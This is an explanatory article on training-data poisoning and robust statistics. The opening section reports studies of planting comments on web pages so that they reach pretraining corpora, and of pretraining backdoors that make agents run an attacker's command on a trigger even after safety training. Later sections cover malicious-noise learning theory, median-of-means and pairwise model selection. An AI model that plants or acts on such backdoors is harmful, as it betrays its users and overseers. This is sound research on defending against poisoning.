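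Their sample contained 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 3.4% of these had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus, then kept 5.5% of the pages that contained them. Multiplying these shares gives the chance that a planted comment on a randomly chosen page would reach the training data:

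0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The filters rejected nearly 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they also rejected about 93% of pages with their original comments. Most rejections therefore seem unrelated to the planted text.

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into a corpus, but the estimate combines results for two very different kinds of text. Their comments were readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. Gibberish might pass the filters less often, and 250 short comments might have too little effect.

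Whether planted text survives also depends on its type and how it reaches a page. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data, because the crawler did not extract it from the page.

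The 0.13% estimate comes from a single set of filters, and companies that build their own corpora may crawl and filter differently. The estimate also does not account for protections against automated posting that are not visible in a stored page.

### Other behaviours, larger models and later training

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with planted product claims, such as that one carmaker is better than another. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the promoted brand. They set the amount of planted text as a fraction, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens can be estimated. Their results therefore provide another check on whether the count matters.

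| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens (approximate) | Rise in preference for the promoted brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The two models shifted by similar amounts after training on similar numbers of planted tokens, even though the planted shares differed tenfold. At the same share of 0.001%, the larger model shifted much more. This fits the finding that the count matters more than the fraction, here for a behaviour that involves readable claims and has no special trigger phrase.

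Later training on clean examples of instructions and answers removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference by 19.0 points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points after the later training.

A more complex planted behaviour proved harder to remove. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that can carry out actions on a computer. The researchers used pretraining data to plant the behaviour of running a command chosen by the attacker, then put the models through several stages of clean training, including safety training.

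In the strongest setting, planted text made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. After all later training, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for about 93% of triggered prompts, compared with 13% for a model with 600 million parameters. Both models had trained on the same amount of planted text, so the difference came from model size. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

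When Hu and colleagues planted only 250 documents, the behaviour did not appear at any of the three model sizes they tried, though they ran each setting once. The number of documents needed therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on whether it has to survive later training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish behaviour would survive realistic safety training, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number needed would stay nearly constant for larger models.

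## How much more harm an adversary can do: the formal results

Suppose a laboratory takes 10,000 measurements and 500 of them are off by 10 units, so ε = 0.05. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the errors mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about 10 × √500, or 224, which moves the average of all the measurements by about 0.02. If an adversary makes all 500 errors positive, their sum is 5,000 and the average moves by 0.5, more than 20 times as far. The average would also move by 0.5 if the 500 measurements came from a miscalibrated sensor that always reads 10 units too high.

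The errors do so much harm because they share a direction, which can also happen without intent. If a fraction ε of n measurements have errors of size b, the average moves by about b · √(ε/n) when the signs are random and by b · ε when they are all the same, so taking more measurements helps only when the signs are random.

The corruption rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the harm. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) ranks several adversaries by strength, and the weakest replaces randomly chosen samples with new samples from the clean distribution. That adversary could replace half the data without biasing the average.

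### Whether it helps to see the data first

Blanc and Valiant prove that an adversary that sees the whole data set before changing it is equivalent to one that has to commit to its changes in advance, if the analyst can collect enough extra data. If a method succeeds with n samples against the adversary that commits in advance, the analyst can collect a larger data set and run the method on n samples drawn from it at random. This succeeds against the adversary that sees everything, roughly because that adversary doesn't know which samples the method will use. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) had already shown the equivalence for adversaries that only add samples, and for algorithms that use the data only through averages.

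The general bound on the data needed grows with the fourth power of n, so a method that needs 100 samples against an adversary that commits in advance might need on the order of 100 million against one that sees the data. Some increase is unavoidable. For example, suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many of a million possible values occur, and an adversary can delete samples. This takes roughly 1,000 samples if the adversary commits in advance and roughly a million if it sees the sample first. Blanc and Valiant also mention a later result on a task with infinitely many possible values, where no finite sample is enough against the adversary that sees the data.

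### Random label flips below one half

Learning theorists have studied the same contrast for wrong labels since the 1980s. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) describe a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from records of past searches. The official has N candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and wants to choose a rule with an error rate of at most α. Because the records might be unrepresentative, the official accepts a small probability δ of failure.

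If all the records are correct, the official can discard every rule that contradicts one of them. With 1,000 candidate rules, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 100 records are enough. But if some labels are wrong, this procedure might discard the right rule too. In Angluin and Laird's method, the official instead chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest records.

To see why this works, suppose each label is flipped independently with probability ε. The right rule disagrees only with the flipped labels, which are a share ε of the records. A rule with error rate d disagrees with a record if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong. The share of such records is

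d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε = ε + d(1 − 2ε)

Any rule with an error rate above α therefore disagrees with at least α(1 − 2ε) more of the records, on average, than the right rule does. At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the right rule disagrees with 20% of the records and every unacceptable rule with at least 26%. The gap is positive whenever ε is below one half, so with enough records the official can detect it. Angluin and Laird prove that it is enough to have

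m ≥ 2 · ln(2N/δ) / (α(1 − 2ε))²

records. With the same 1,000 rules, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Share of labels flipped | Gap in disagreement | Records that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 3,300 |
| 20% | 6 points | 5,900 |
| 40% | 2 points | 53,000 |
| 49% | 0.2 points | 5.3 million |

These numbers are cautious, and Laird had already derived smaller ones in his 1987 dissertation.

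The official doesn't need to know ε in advance. Angluin and Laird's procedure first tests 1/4 as an upper limit on ε, then 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to one half and collecting more records each time. It stops when some rule's disagreement rate is clearly below the limit being tested. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), which reworks this procedure, points out that the procedure can return too low a limit if chance makes some rule look much better than it is.

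The result depends on every record having the same chance of a flip. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, both of which should be labelled "yes". The first makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels flipped. The second makes up 90% and has 48% flipped. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is still below half. The right rule conflicts with all of these wrong labels, but a rule that labels the first kind "no" conflicts with only 47.2% of the labels in the data. Even with unlimited data, choosing the rule that conflicts with the fewest labels would give the wrong rule, although no adversary was involved.

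Random flips are also much harder to tolerate if the official sees only records marked "smuggler". Kearns and Li prove in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that the tolerable rate then drops from one half to below α/(1 + α), or 9.1% for α = 0.1. Innocent travellers mistakenly marked "smuggler" may look like another kind of smuggler, and the official has no records marked "innocent" to compare them with.

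### Malicious errors

In the malicious error model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, each record is still selected for corruption at random, with probability ε, but an adversary that knows the correct rule chooses the replacement. Kearns and Li justify the model partly on the grounds that accidents, such as hardware faults and bursts of transmission errors, can corrupt data unpredictably. They therefore prefer not to assume that errors have a convenient form.

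They prove that even with both kinds of record, no method can guarantee an error rate below α once ε reaches α/(1 + α). The proof constructs two situations that require different rules but produce the same data. In the customs example, suppose that travellers with false-bottomed cases are always smugglers and travellers without luggage are always innocent. Either red suitcases belong to smugglers and blue ones to innocent travellers, or the reverse, and the official has to find out which.

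If red suitcases belong to smugglers, the genuine records might cover 900 smugglers with false-bottomed cases, 100 smugglers with red suitcases, 900 innocent travellers without luggage and 100 with blue suitcases. The smugglers then corrupt the official's training. They plant contraband on 100 travellers with blue suitcases and send 100 of their own people through with empty red ones. The official sees these records:

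| Traveller | Recorded as smuggler | Recorded as innocent |
|---|---|---|
| False-bottomed case | 900 | 0 |
| Red suitcase | 100 | 100 |
| Blue suitcase | 100 | 100 |
| No luggage | 0 | 900 |

If blue suitcases belong to smugglers instead, the gang can swap the colours in its plan and produce the same table. Whatever the official decides about red suitcases is wrong in one of the two situations. That mistake alone affects 10% of the smugglers or 10% of the innocent travellers, so the official cannot guarantee an error rate below 10% for both groups. More records would not help, because they would have the same proportions.

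The gang supplied 200 of the 2,200 records, or 9.1%. In general, the two situations look the same when the planted share ε equals the share of genuine records it has to balance, (1 − ε)α. Solving for ε gives the limit of α/(1 + α). At higher rates, the adversary can leave some records alone.

If flips were random at the same rate of 9.1%, about 3,200 records would be enough to overcome them, because about 91% of the records for each colour would still be right. The gang's records, however, make up half of those for red and blue suitcases, the only records that could settle the question.

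Below the limit, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records works again. Angluin and Laird show that the right rule disagrees with at most a fraction ε of the records, while an unacceptable rule disagrees with at least α(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, these bounds are 5% and 9.5%, so enough data will distinguish the two rules.

An adversary that sees all the records and chooses which ones to corrupt, as in the strong contamination model, can do about twice as much damage as malicious errors can. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the lowest error rate that a learner can guarantee as ε/(1 − ε) for malicious errors and 2ε for the stronger adversary. At ε = 0.05, these limits are 5.3% and 10%.

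The customs example shows where the factor of two comes from. The stronger adversary can make the colours uninformative by changing only 100 labels in the 2,000 genuine records, half of the labels for each colour. An inspector who cannot tell red from blue and guesses the colour would also spoil 100 records on average, with the same result. These random errors do as much harm as the stronger adversary because they affect only the decisive records.

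These limits apply to learners that always give the same answer for the same input. An official who tossed a coin for every red or blue suitcase would, on average, be wrong about only 5% of smugglers and 5% of innocent travellers in either situation. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a randomised strategy that tolerates malicious error rates up to nearly 2α/(1 + 2α), which is 16.7% for α = 0.1.

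The factor of two also assumes unlimited computing time. For fast algorithms, Blanc, Huang and colleagues find that the difference between the two adversaries depends on whether the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs. If it does, any class of rules that is learnable despite malicious errors is also learnable against the stronger adversary at the same corruption rate, with a somewhat larger error. For distributions known in advance, they construct artificial classes of rules for which the tolerable corruption rates differ by an arbitrarily large factor. This result relies on a standard assumption from cryptography.

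### Adversaries and heavy tails

On heavy-tailed data, whose extreme values are genuine, the ordinary average is usually accurate but occasionally very inaccurate. For 10,000 samples from a distribution with a variance of 1, its typical error is 0.01. But an analyst who knows only the variance, and wants an error bound with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing, has to allow for an error of up to 10. The best methods reduce this bound to about 0.05, times a constant that does not depend on the data. A good method for heavy-tailed data therefore needs a very small probability of failure, whereas a method for adversarial data is usually considered successful if it works with a constant probability, such as 90%.

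Cherapanamjeri and Lee prove that the second kind of success implies the first. Suppose a deterministic method gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 90% when an adversary can change any share ε of the n samples. On data with no adversary, the same method then fails with probability at most

2 · e^(−ε²n)

For 1,000 samples and ε = 0.1, that is about one in 11,000. The result holds for any independent samples, whatever the tails of their distribution.

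The proof considers all the data sets that chance might produce. A data set is safe if the method gives an acceptable answer whichever samples, up to εn, an adversary changes. Safe data sets have a total probability of at least 90%. If an unlucky data set differs from a safe one in at most εn samples, an adversary could have made it from the safe one, so the method must give an acceptable answer on it too. For example, an insurer's data for a year with five unusual floods may differ from the data for an ordinary year in only five claims.

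The last step is to show that nearly every data set is this close to a safe one. Coin tosses illustrate why. In 1,000 tosses, the chance of getting at most 520 heads is about 90%. Changing at most 100 tosses is enough to bring any sequence with up to 620 heads within that limit, and the chance of getting more than 620 is less than one in a trillion. The same is true of any independent samples. If a set of outcomes has a probability of 90%, changing a fixed share of the samples can turn almost any outcome into one from that set.

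The method has to be deterministic. A method that randomly gave a useless answer 5% of the time could still meet the 90% requirement, but its probability of failure would never fall below 5%.

A method can work very well on heavy-tailed data and still fail against an adversary. A finite variance limits how many genuine values can be extreme. At most 5% of a distribution can lie more than about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean, but an adversary that controls 5% of the sample can place all of those points a thousand standard deviations away.

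Cherapanamjeri and Lee construct a method for estimating averages that exploits this difference. It first computes a robust estimate and finds the direction in which the data are most spread out, giving little weight to the most extreme points. It then shifts the estimate in that direction by an amount proportional to the spread. In heavy-tailed data, extreme points become rare quickly enough that this shift stays within the best possible margin of error. An adversary can plant enough distant points to make the spread, and therefore the shift, arbitrarily large.

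Nobody would use this method in practice, but it shows that an analyst can't rely on cleaning adversarial data a little and then applying any good method for heavy-tailed data. Cherapanamjeri and Lee prove that, for estimating averages, the cleaning itself would have to remove or neutralise almost all the harmful outliers.

### Why the theorems do not transfer directly to deep networks

The guarantee for random flips assumes that the right rule disagrees with the fewest labels. This assumption fails for a network that can memorise. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues described above, networks fitted wrong labels perfectly and so disagreed with none of the training labels, while a network that had learned the right rule would have disagreed with every wrong one. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible even for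 simple kinds of rules, and network training does not search exhaustively for it.

Versions of the guarantee also cover infinite classes of rules, but the number of examples they require grows with the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that on the order of d/(α · (½ − ε)²) examples are enough. A network that could fit every labelling of 50,000 images would have a d of at least 50,000. At ε = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the formula then gives at least 50 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Networks often learn well from far fewer examples, for reasons the theorem does not cover.

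The impossibility result for malicious errors applies to every learner, including deep networks, but it concerns the worst combination of rule, data and adversary. It does not imply that every training set with 9.1% bad examples is useless. It also covers only errors on inputs from the clean distribution. In the experiment with 250 planted documents, ε was 0.00016% for the largest model, so the theorem would rule out only extremely low error rates. The attack still worked because the harm appeared only on prompts with the trigger phrase, which the theorem does not cover.

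Cherapanamjeri and Lee's theorem applies to methods that already withstand an adversary, and ordinary network training has no such guarantee. Training also uses random starting values and batches. Fixing the random seed would make it deterministic but would not provide the guarantee.

These results apply mainly to averages, covariances and linear regression, where the goal is to get close to one true set of parameters. A neural network has no single true set, since different parameters can produce the same predictions. The bounds also weaken as the number of parameters grows. For linear regression, one term in the error bound is √(number of parameters / number of examples). With the 1.6 million parameters and 50,000 images of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, this term would be 5.7, in units where the noise in the answers has a standard deviation of at most 1.

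## Median-of-means: averaging in blocks and taking the median

Median-of-means estimates the average of a set of numbers so that a few wildly wrong values cannot ruin the estimate. The analyst splits n samples into k blocks of m samples each, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages.

For example, a commuter records 15 journeys to work, in minutes, and types the eighth as 3,100 instead of 31. With five blocks of three journeys, the averages are:

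| Block | Journey times | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31, 28, 34 | 31 |
| 2 | 29, 33, 37 | 33 |
| 3 | 30, 3,100, 32 | 1,054 |
| 4 | 27, 35, 34 | 32 |
| 5 | 30, 26, 34 | 30 |

The ordinary average of all 15 entries is 236 minutes. Without the typing error, it would have been 31.4. The median of the block averages is 32, and it would still be 32 if the mistyped entry were 3 million.

The plain median of the 15 entries is also 32 and is easier to compute, but on skewed data it can be far from the average. If most of an insurer's customers claim nothing in a given year, for example, the median claim is zero, and an insurer that set its prices by the median would go bankrupt. Averages of several claims are less skewed than single claims, and with large enough blocks they roughly follow a bell curve, whose median and mean are the same. The block size sets a compromise between the ordinary average,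 which the method gives when there is only one block, and the plain median, which it gives when each block holds one sample.

Nemirovsky and Yudin described the method in a 1983 book on optimisation. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani introduced it independently in 1986 for approximate counting, which uses a randomised algorithm to estimate a number too large to count exactly. Running such an algorithm several times and taking the median answer makes a large error much less likely. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020) traces the recent revival of interest to 2011 work by Audibert and Catoni, who judged estimators by how often they make large errors instead of by their average squared error.

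### Why large errors are rare

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof that the median-of-means estimate is rarely far from the true mean. The proof assumes that there are no outliers and that the samples are drawn independently from one distribution with mean μ and finite standard deviation σ.

The average of m samples has a standard deviation of σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity with finite variance lies more than t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². With t = 2, this means that each block average differs from μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4.

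The median can be off by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the block averages are. If the median is too high by that much, so is every block average above it, and if it is too low by that much, so is every block average below it.

On average, at most a quarter of the blocks miss. Since the blocks are independent, it becomes very unlikely that half of them miss as their number grows. With five blocks, the probability that three or more miss is at most 10%. With 11 blocks, the probability that six or more miss is at most 3.4%. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the share of independent events that occur can exceed its expected value, gives a looser but simpler formula:

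P(the median misses by more than 2σ/√m) ≤ e^(−2k·(1/4)²) = e^(−k/8)

To keep the failure probability below δ, the analyst needs k = 8 · ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up. Since m = n/k, the error is then at most

σ · √(32 · ln(1/δ) / n)

### Comparison with the ordinary average

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 samples with σ = 1 and accepts a failure probability of 0.001. The formula gives 56 blocks of 178 samples each, and the error bound is 2/√178, or about 0.15. For the ordinary average, Chebyshev's inequality gives an error bound of σ/√(nδ), or about 0.32.

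Lugosi and Mendelson say that 0.32 is essentially the best possible bound for the ordinary average if the analyst knows only that the variance is finite. To see why, suppose each sample is zero, except for a one-in-ten-million chance that it is 3,162 or −3,162, with equal probability. The standard deviation is 1. The chance that 10,000 samples include such a value is about 0.001, and one such value moves the ordinary average by 0.32. In median-of-means it affects only one of the 56 blocks, so the estimate stays at zero.

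The advantage depends on how rare the failures have to be:

| Failure probability | Blocks | Error bound, median-of-means | Error bound, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 0.1% | 56 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| One in a million | 111 | 0.21 | 10 |

The ordinary average has a better guarantee than median-of-means until the failure probability δ falls to about one in 160. Below that, the average's error bound grows much faster because it depends on 1/δ, while the median-of-means bound depends only on the logarithm of 1/δ.

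These are worst-case bounds. On data that follow a bell curve, median-of-means is less accurate than the ordinary average, which stays within 0.033 of the true mean with 99.9% probability for 10,000 samples. The variance of median-of-means approaches π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the ordinary average when the number of blocks grows slowly enough for the bias from skew to vanish, according to *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants* (2022). With well-behaved data, median-of-means would therefore need about 57% more samples to match the ordinary average's accuracy.

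No method can do much better in the worst case. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, for any estimator, some distribution with standard deviation σ causes an error above σ · √(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. The median-of-means bound is √32 (about 5.7) times as large.

The analyst has to choose δ before choosing the number of blocks. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no single estimate can have guarantees of this quality at very different levels of δ if the analyst knows only that the variance is finite. If the tails are light enough that the average of |x − μ|³ is also finite, any number of blocks up to the order of √n gives a similar bound for a range of failure probabilities.

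Median-of-means even works for some distributions with infinite variance, although it needs more data. If such a distribution has a finite average of |x − μ|^1.5, the error bound shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many samples instead of 100.

### How clean blocks outvote outliers

An outlier can spoil only the block it falls into. If 50 of 1,000 samples are outliers, at most 50 blocks contain one, so with more than 100 blocks the clean ones form a majority. In general, the number of blocks has to exceed twice the number of outliers:

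k > 2εn, or equivalently m < 1/(2ε)

The median then lies between the lowest and the highest average of the clean blocks, however extreme the outliers are.

Using more blocks than this minimum gives better protection. De Juan and Mazuelas count how many places outliers can move the median in the ranking of block averages. With 101 blocks and no outliers, the median is the 51st average. Ten outliers can change at most ten averages, so the new median must lie between the 41st and 61st original averages. If the data follow a bell curve, those two averages are each only about a quarter of a block average's standard deviation from the middle. Fifty outliers could move the median to the lowest or highest original average, even though most blocks would still be clean.

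Laforgue and colleagues assume that the data consist of informative samples and arbitrary outliers, and they prove error bounds for any corruption rate below 50%. The bounds grow without limit as the rate approaches 50%. An analyst who doesn't know the rate can use an overestimate, but this makes the bound larger.

Collecting more data does not help much if the corruption rate stays the same. With 500 outliers in 10,000 samples, each block must still contain fewer than ten samples. Laforgue and colleagues point out that the estimate is only about as accurate as the average of one clean block, so it stops improving once the blocks stop growing. If the number of outliers stayed at 50, each block could contain up to 99 samples.

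### Random corruption allows only slightly larger blocks

The condition m < 1/(2ε) keeps most blocks clean even in the worst placement, where each outlier falls in a different block. If each sample is an outlier independently with probability ε, some blocks contain several outliers, so more blocks stay clean. A block of m samples is clean with probability (1 − ε)^m. At ε = 5%, this is 51.3% for a block of 13 and 48.8% for a block of 14. A block is therefore more likely than not to be clean up to m = 13, whereas the worst placement requires m < 10.

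| Corruption rate ε | Largest block, worst placement | Largest block, random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 68 |
| 5% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 3 |

For small ε, the second limit is about 1.39 times the first. The error of a block average shrinks with the square root of the block size, so blocks that are 39% larger reduce it by only 15%. Randomly placed outliers seldom share a block. If 50 outliers fall at random among 100 blocks of ten, they spoil about 40 blocks, while an adversary can spoil 50.

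In the earlier laboratory example, random corruption did little harm to the ordinary average because the errors had random signs. Random placement alone gives median-of-means little advantage.

An analyst can also shuffle the samples before forming the blocks, so that an adversary can't control which blocks the corrupted samples fall in. But shuffling can spread a run of bad readings across more blocks. Suppose a hospital thermometer fails for a morning and produces 50 bad readings in a row, out of 1,000 that will be divided into blocks of ten. The bad readings affect only five or six blocks if the readings stay in order, but about 40 of the 100 blocks after shuffling. If the readings stay in order, however, blocks from different times may not be comparable.

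A proof by de Juan and Mazuelas also shows that an adversary needs to know very little. If the analyst prepares for the worst case by using between 2 and 2.5 times as many blocks as there are outliers, an adversary can cause an error of the order of σ√ε by picking samples at random and making them extremely large. The probability of this error does not shrink as the dataset grows, even if the clean data follow a bell curve. A sensor that occasionally gives huge readings could cause the same error.

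### How the error grows with the corruption rate

With enough data, the remaining error depends mainly on ε and the shape of the clean distribution. If the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, 2.5 blocks per outlier is reasonable. Each block then contains m = 1/(2.5ε) points. A block average has an error of order σ/√m, so the estimate has an error of order σ√ε. De Juan and Mazuelas prove this for corruption rates up to 40%, under strong contamination.

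No method can improve on that order for all distributions with finite variance. Suppose 1% of an insurer's customers each claim £10,000 and the rest claim nothing. The average claim is £100, and the standard deviation is about £1,000. An adversary that controls 1% of the records can change every claim to zero, which makes the records look like those of an insurer whose customers never claim. The two insurers' true averages differ by £100, which is a tenth of the standard deviation, or σ√ε.

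If the tails are light, meaning that extreme values are very rare, an adversary can do less damage, but median-of-means benefits only partly from this. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that its error can fall to the order of σ · ε^(2/3), and that for some skewed distributions no block size does better.

The exponent of 2/3 comes from two errors that depend on the block size in opposite ways. Outliers can spoil a share εm of the blocks, which moves the median by roughly that share of the ranking. Because the block averages are spread over a width of about σ/√m, the resulting error is about

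εm · σ/√m = σ · ε√m

Skew causes the second error, which is of the order of σ/m. Larger blocks reduce this error because their averages are more symmetric, but they increase the first error. The two errors are equal when m = ε^(−2/3), and both are then σ · ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.1%, for example, this gives blocks of 100 samples and an error of roughly 0.01σ from each source.

The trimmed mean does better on such data. It discards equal numbers of the lowest and highest samples and averages the rest. The table compares how the errors scale, with the values at ε = 1% in brackets. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the values do not predict actual errors.

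| Clean data | Median-of-means | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | √ε (0.10) | √ε (0.10) |
| Tails as light as a bell curve's, possibly skewed | ε^(2/3) (0.046) | ε · √ln(1/ε) (0.021) |
| Bell curve | ε (0.010) | ε · √ln(1/ε) (0.021) |

*Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) describes the trimmed mean as performing as well as one can hope under both heavy tails and adversarial corruption. For data that follow a bell curve, however, median-of-means has the better rate. De Juan and Mazuelas prove the same rate for a class of symmetric distributions, including some with heavy tails. In their simulations on one of these, the trimmed mean did not seem to benefit from the symmetry as much as median-of-means did.

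Each of the three rates for median-of-means requires a different number of blocks. The first requires about 2.5εn, the second a multiple of ε^(2/3) · n, and the third a fixed share of n, such as a fifth. To choose the number, the analyst has to know what kind of data to expect. The trimmed mean does not need this adjustment.

### Skewed data and small blocks

A calculation for ε = 5% shows how much block size matters. Suppose the corrupted samples are chosen at random and each becomes an extremely low value. The table gives the error that remains however much data the analyst collects, for a bell curve and an exponential distribution, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exponential distribution, which often describes waiting times, is strongly skewed, with many short waits and a few long ones.

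| Block size m | Blocks with an outlier | Error, bell curve | Error, exponential | Error, exponential without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 37% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 13 | 49% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

The plain median works best on the bell curve, where larger blocks only give the outliers more influence. On the exponential data, the plain median is 0.31 too low even without outliers, because more than half of the waits are shorter than the average wait. Blocks of about four give the smallest total error on this data. A block of 13 is still more likely than not to contain no outliers, but blocks of that size perform worse than the plain median on both kinds of data.

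The outliers in this example are all too low, and the median of the skewed data is too low as well, so the two errors add up. If the outliers were too high, the errors would partly cancel, but an analyst who doesn't know the direction of the errors cannot rely on this.

### Errors that every block shares

Median-of-means removes the influence of a minority of blocks, so it cannot correct an error that affects them all. Suppose ward temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. In one hospital, a random 5% of readings are 5 degrees too high, while in another, every reading is 0.25 degrees too high. The ordinary average is 0.25 degrees too high in both. With plenty of data and blocks of nine readings, median-of-means reduces the error to about 0.13 degrees in the first hospital but leaves it at 0.25 in the second.

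If the blocks are too large, the first problem becomes the second. With 1,000 readings per block, each block in the first hospital contains about 50 bad readings, so nearly every block average is about 0.25 degrees too high, and so is the median.

Convenience sampling usually causes errors of this kind. In the website poll described earlier, every large random block of respondents would be wrong by about the same 2.5 points, and so would the median. The blocks would agree closely, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

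### Corruption rates of a third or more

At high corruption rates, the blocks have to be so small that the method becomes the plain median or close to it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with data where each sample has a one-third chance of being an outlier. The clean samples are 1 or −1 with equal probability, so their true mean is 0, and every outlier is the same huge number.

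No block size brings the estimate close to 0. A block of two has no outliers with probability (2/3)², or 44%, and the probability is lower for larger blocks. With enough blocks, most will contain an outlier, so the median of their averages will be huge. With blocks of one, a third of the values are −1, a third are 1 and a third are huge, so the median settles at 1.

This is consistent with the finding of Laforgue and colleagues that the method can handle any corruption rate below 50%. Their bound rules out only errors that grow without limit as the outliers become more extreme. The plain median in the example is wrong by 1, exactly one standard deviation of the clean data, and the bound allows an error of that size at such a high corruption rate.

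Goldwasser and colleagues propose the reverse procedure, mean-of-medians, which averages the medians of the blocks. Their guarantee requires the whole data set, including the outliers, to come from a distribution symmetric around the true mean. Their own example does not meet this condition, and mean-of-medians would also settle at 1 there. If half of the huge values were negative, mean-of-medians would get close to 0 with enough data, but so would median-of-means with blocks of two. The trouble in this example therefore comes more from the outliers being one-sided than from the order of the two steps.

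### Estimating many averages at once

An analyst often needs many averages from the same data, such as the average loss of each of 1,000 candidate models. The probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. To keep that sum to at most 0.001, each estimate may fail with probability at most one in a million. The number of blocks depends on the logarithm of the failure probability, so it rises only from 56 for a single estimate to 111 for each of the 1,000.

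Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, extend this argument to infinite families of functions that a finite set can approximate well on most of the blocks. They consider heavy-tailed data but not outliers from another source. They note that the running time for a single average is nearly proportional to the number of samples. Separate computers can each average a block and send back one number. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) says that it is difficult to divide the work this way for Catoni's estimator, a rival method that reduces the weight of extreme values.

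Median-of-means is harder to apply to vectors, because they have no natural order from which to pick the middle one. The update to a network at each training step is an average of this kind, with one number for every parameter. Lugosi and Mendelson list several definitions of a median for vectors, such as taking the median of each coordinate separately, and say it is not clear which works best in this setting. Laforgue and colleagues call the difficulty of computing median-of-means in high dimensions an important drawback. This difficulty does not arise when an analyst uses median-of-means to compare models by their losses, because a model's average loss on a block is a single number however many parameters the model has.

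## Le Cam's principle: choosing a model by pairwise tests

Le Cam's principle is to choose a model by comparing the candidates in pairs. The analyst uses a statistical test to decide which model in each pair fits the data better, then chooses a model from the results of all the tests. An obvious alternative when using median-of-means in training is to score each candidate separately by the median of its average losses on the blocks and choose the model with the lowest score.

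Lucien Le Cam developed this approach in works of 1973 and 1986. Most later research measured errors with the Hellinger distance, which compares probability distributions. In *Learning from MOM's principles*, Lecué and Lerasle (2017) use median-of-means for the tests, so the approach works with ordinary losses such as squared loss.

### Le Cam's construction

Let f* be the candidate with the lowest true risk, which is the average loss over all possible cases. The analyst wants a model close to f* under some distance d(f, g), such as the typical difference between the predictions of f and g.

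For each pair of candidates, the test computes T(g, f), an estimate of the risk of f minus the risk of g. If T(g, f) is zero or more, g beats f. Swapping the models only changes the sign, so at least one of them always beats the other.

The analyst then takes three steps:

1. For each candidate f, list all the candidates that beat it.
2. Find the largest distance between f and any candidate on its list. This is the radius of f, written C(f).
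3. Choose the candidate with the smallest radius, written f̂.

A candidate far from f* should lose to f* and so have a large radius. The best candidate should lose only to models that are almost as good, and these should be close to it.

The chosen model is never further from the best one than the best one's own radius:

d(f̂, f*) ≤ C(f*)

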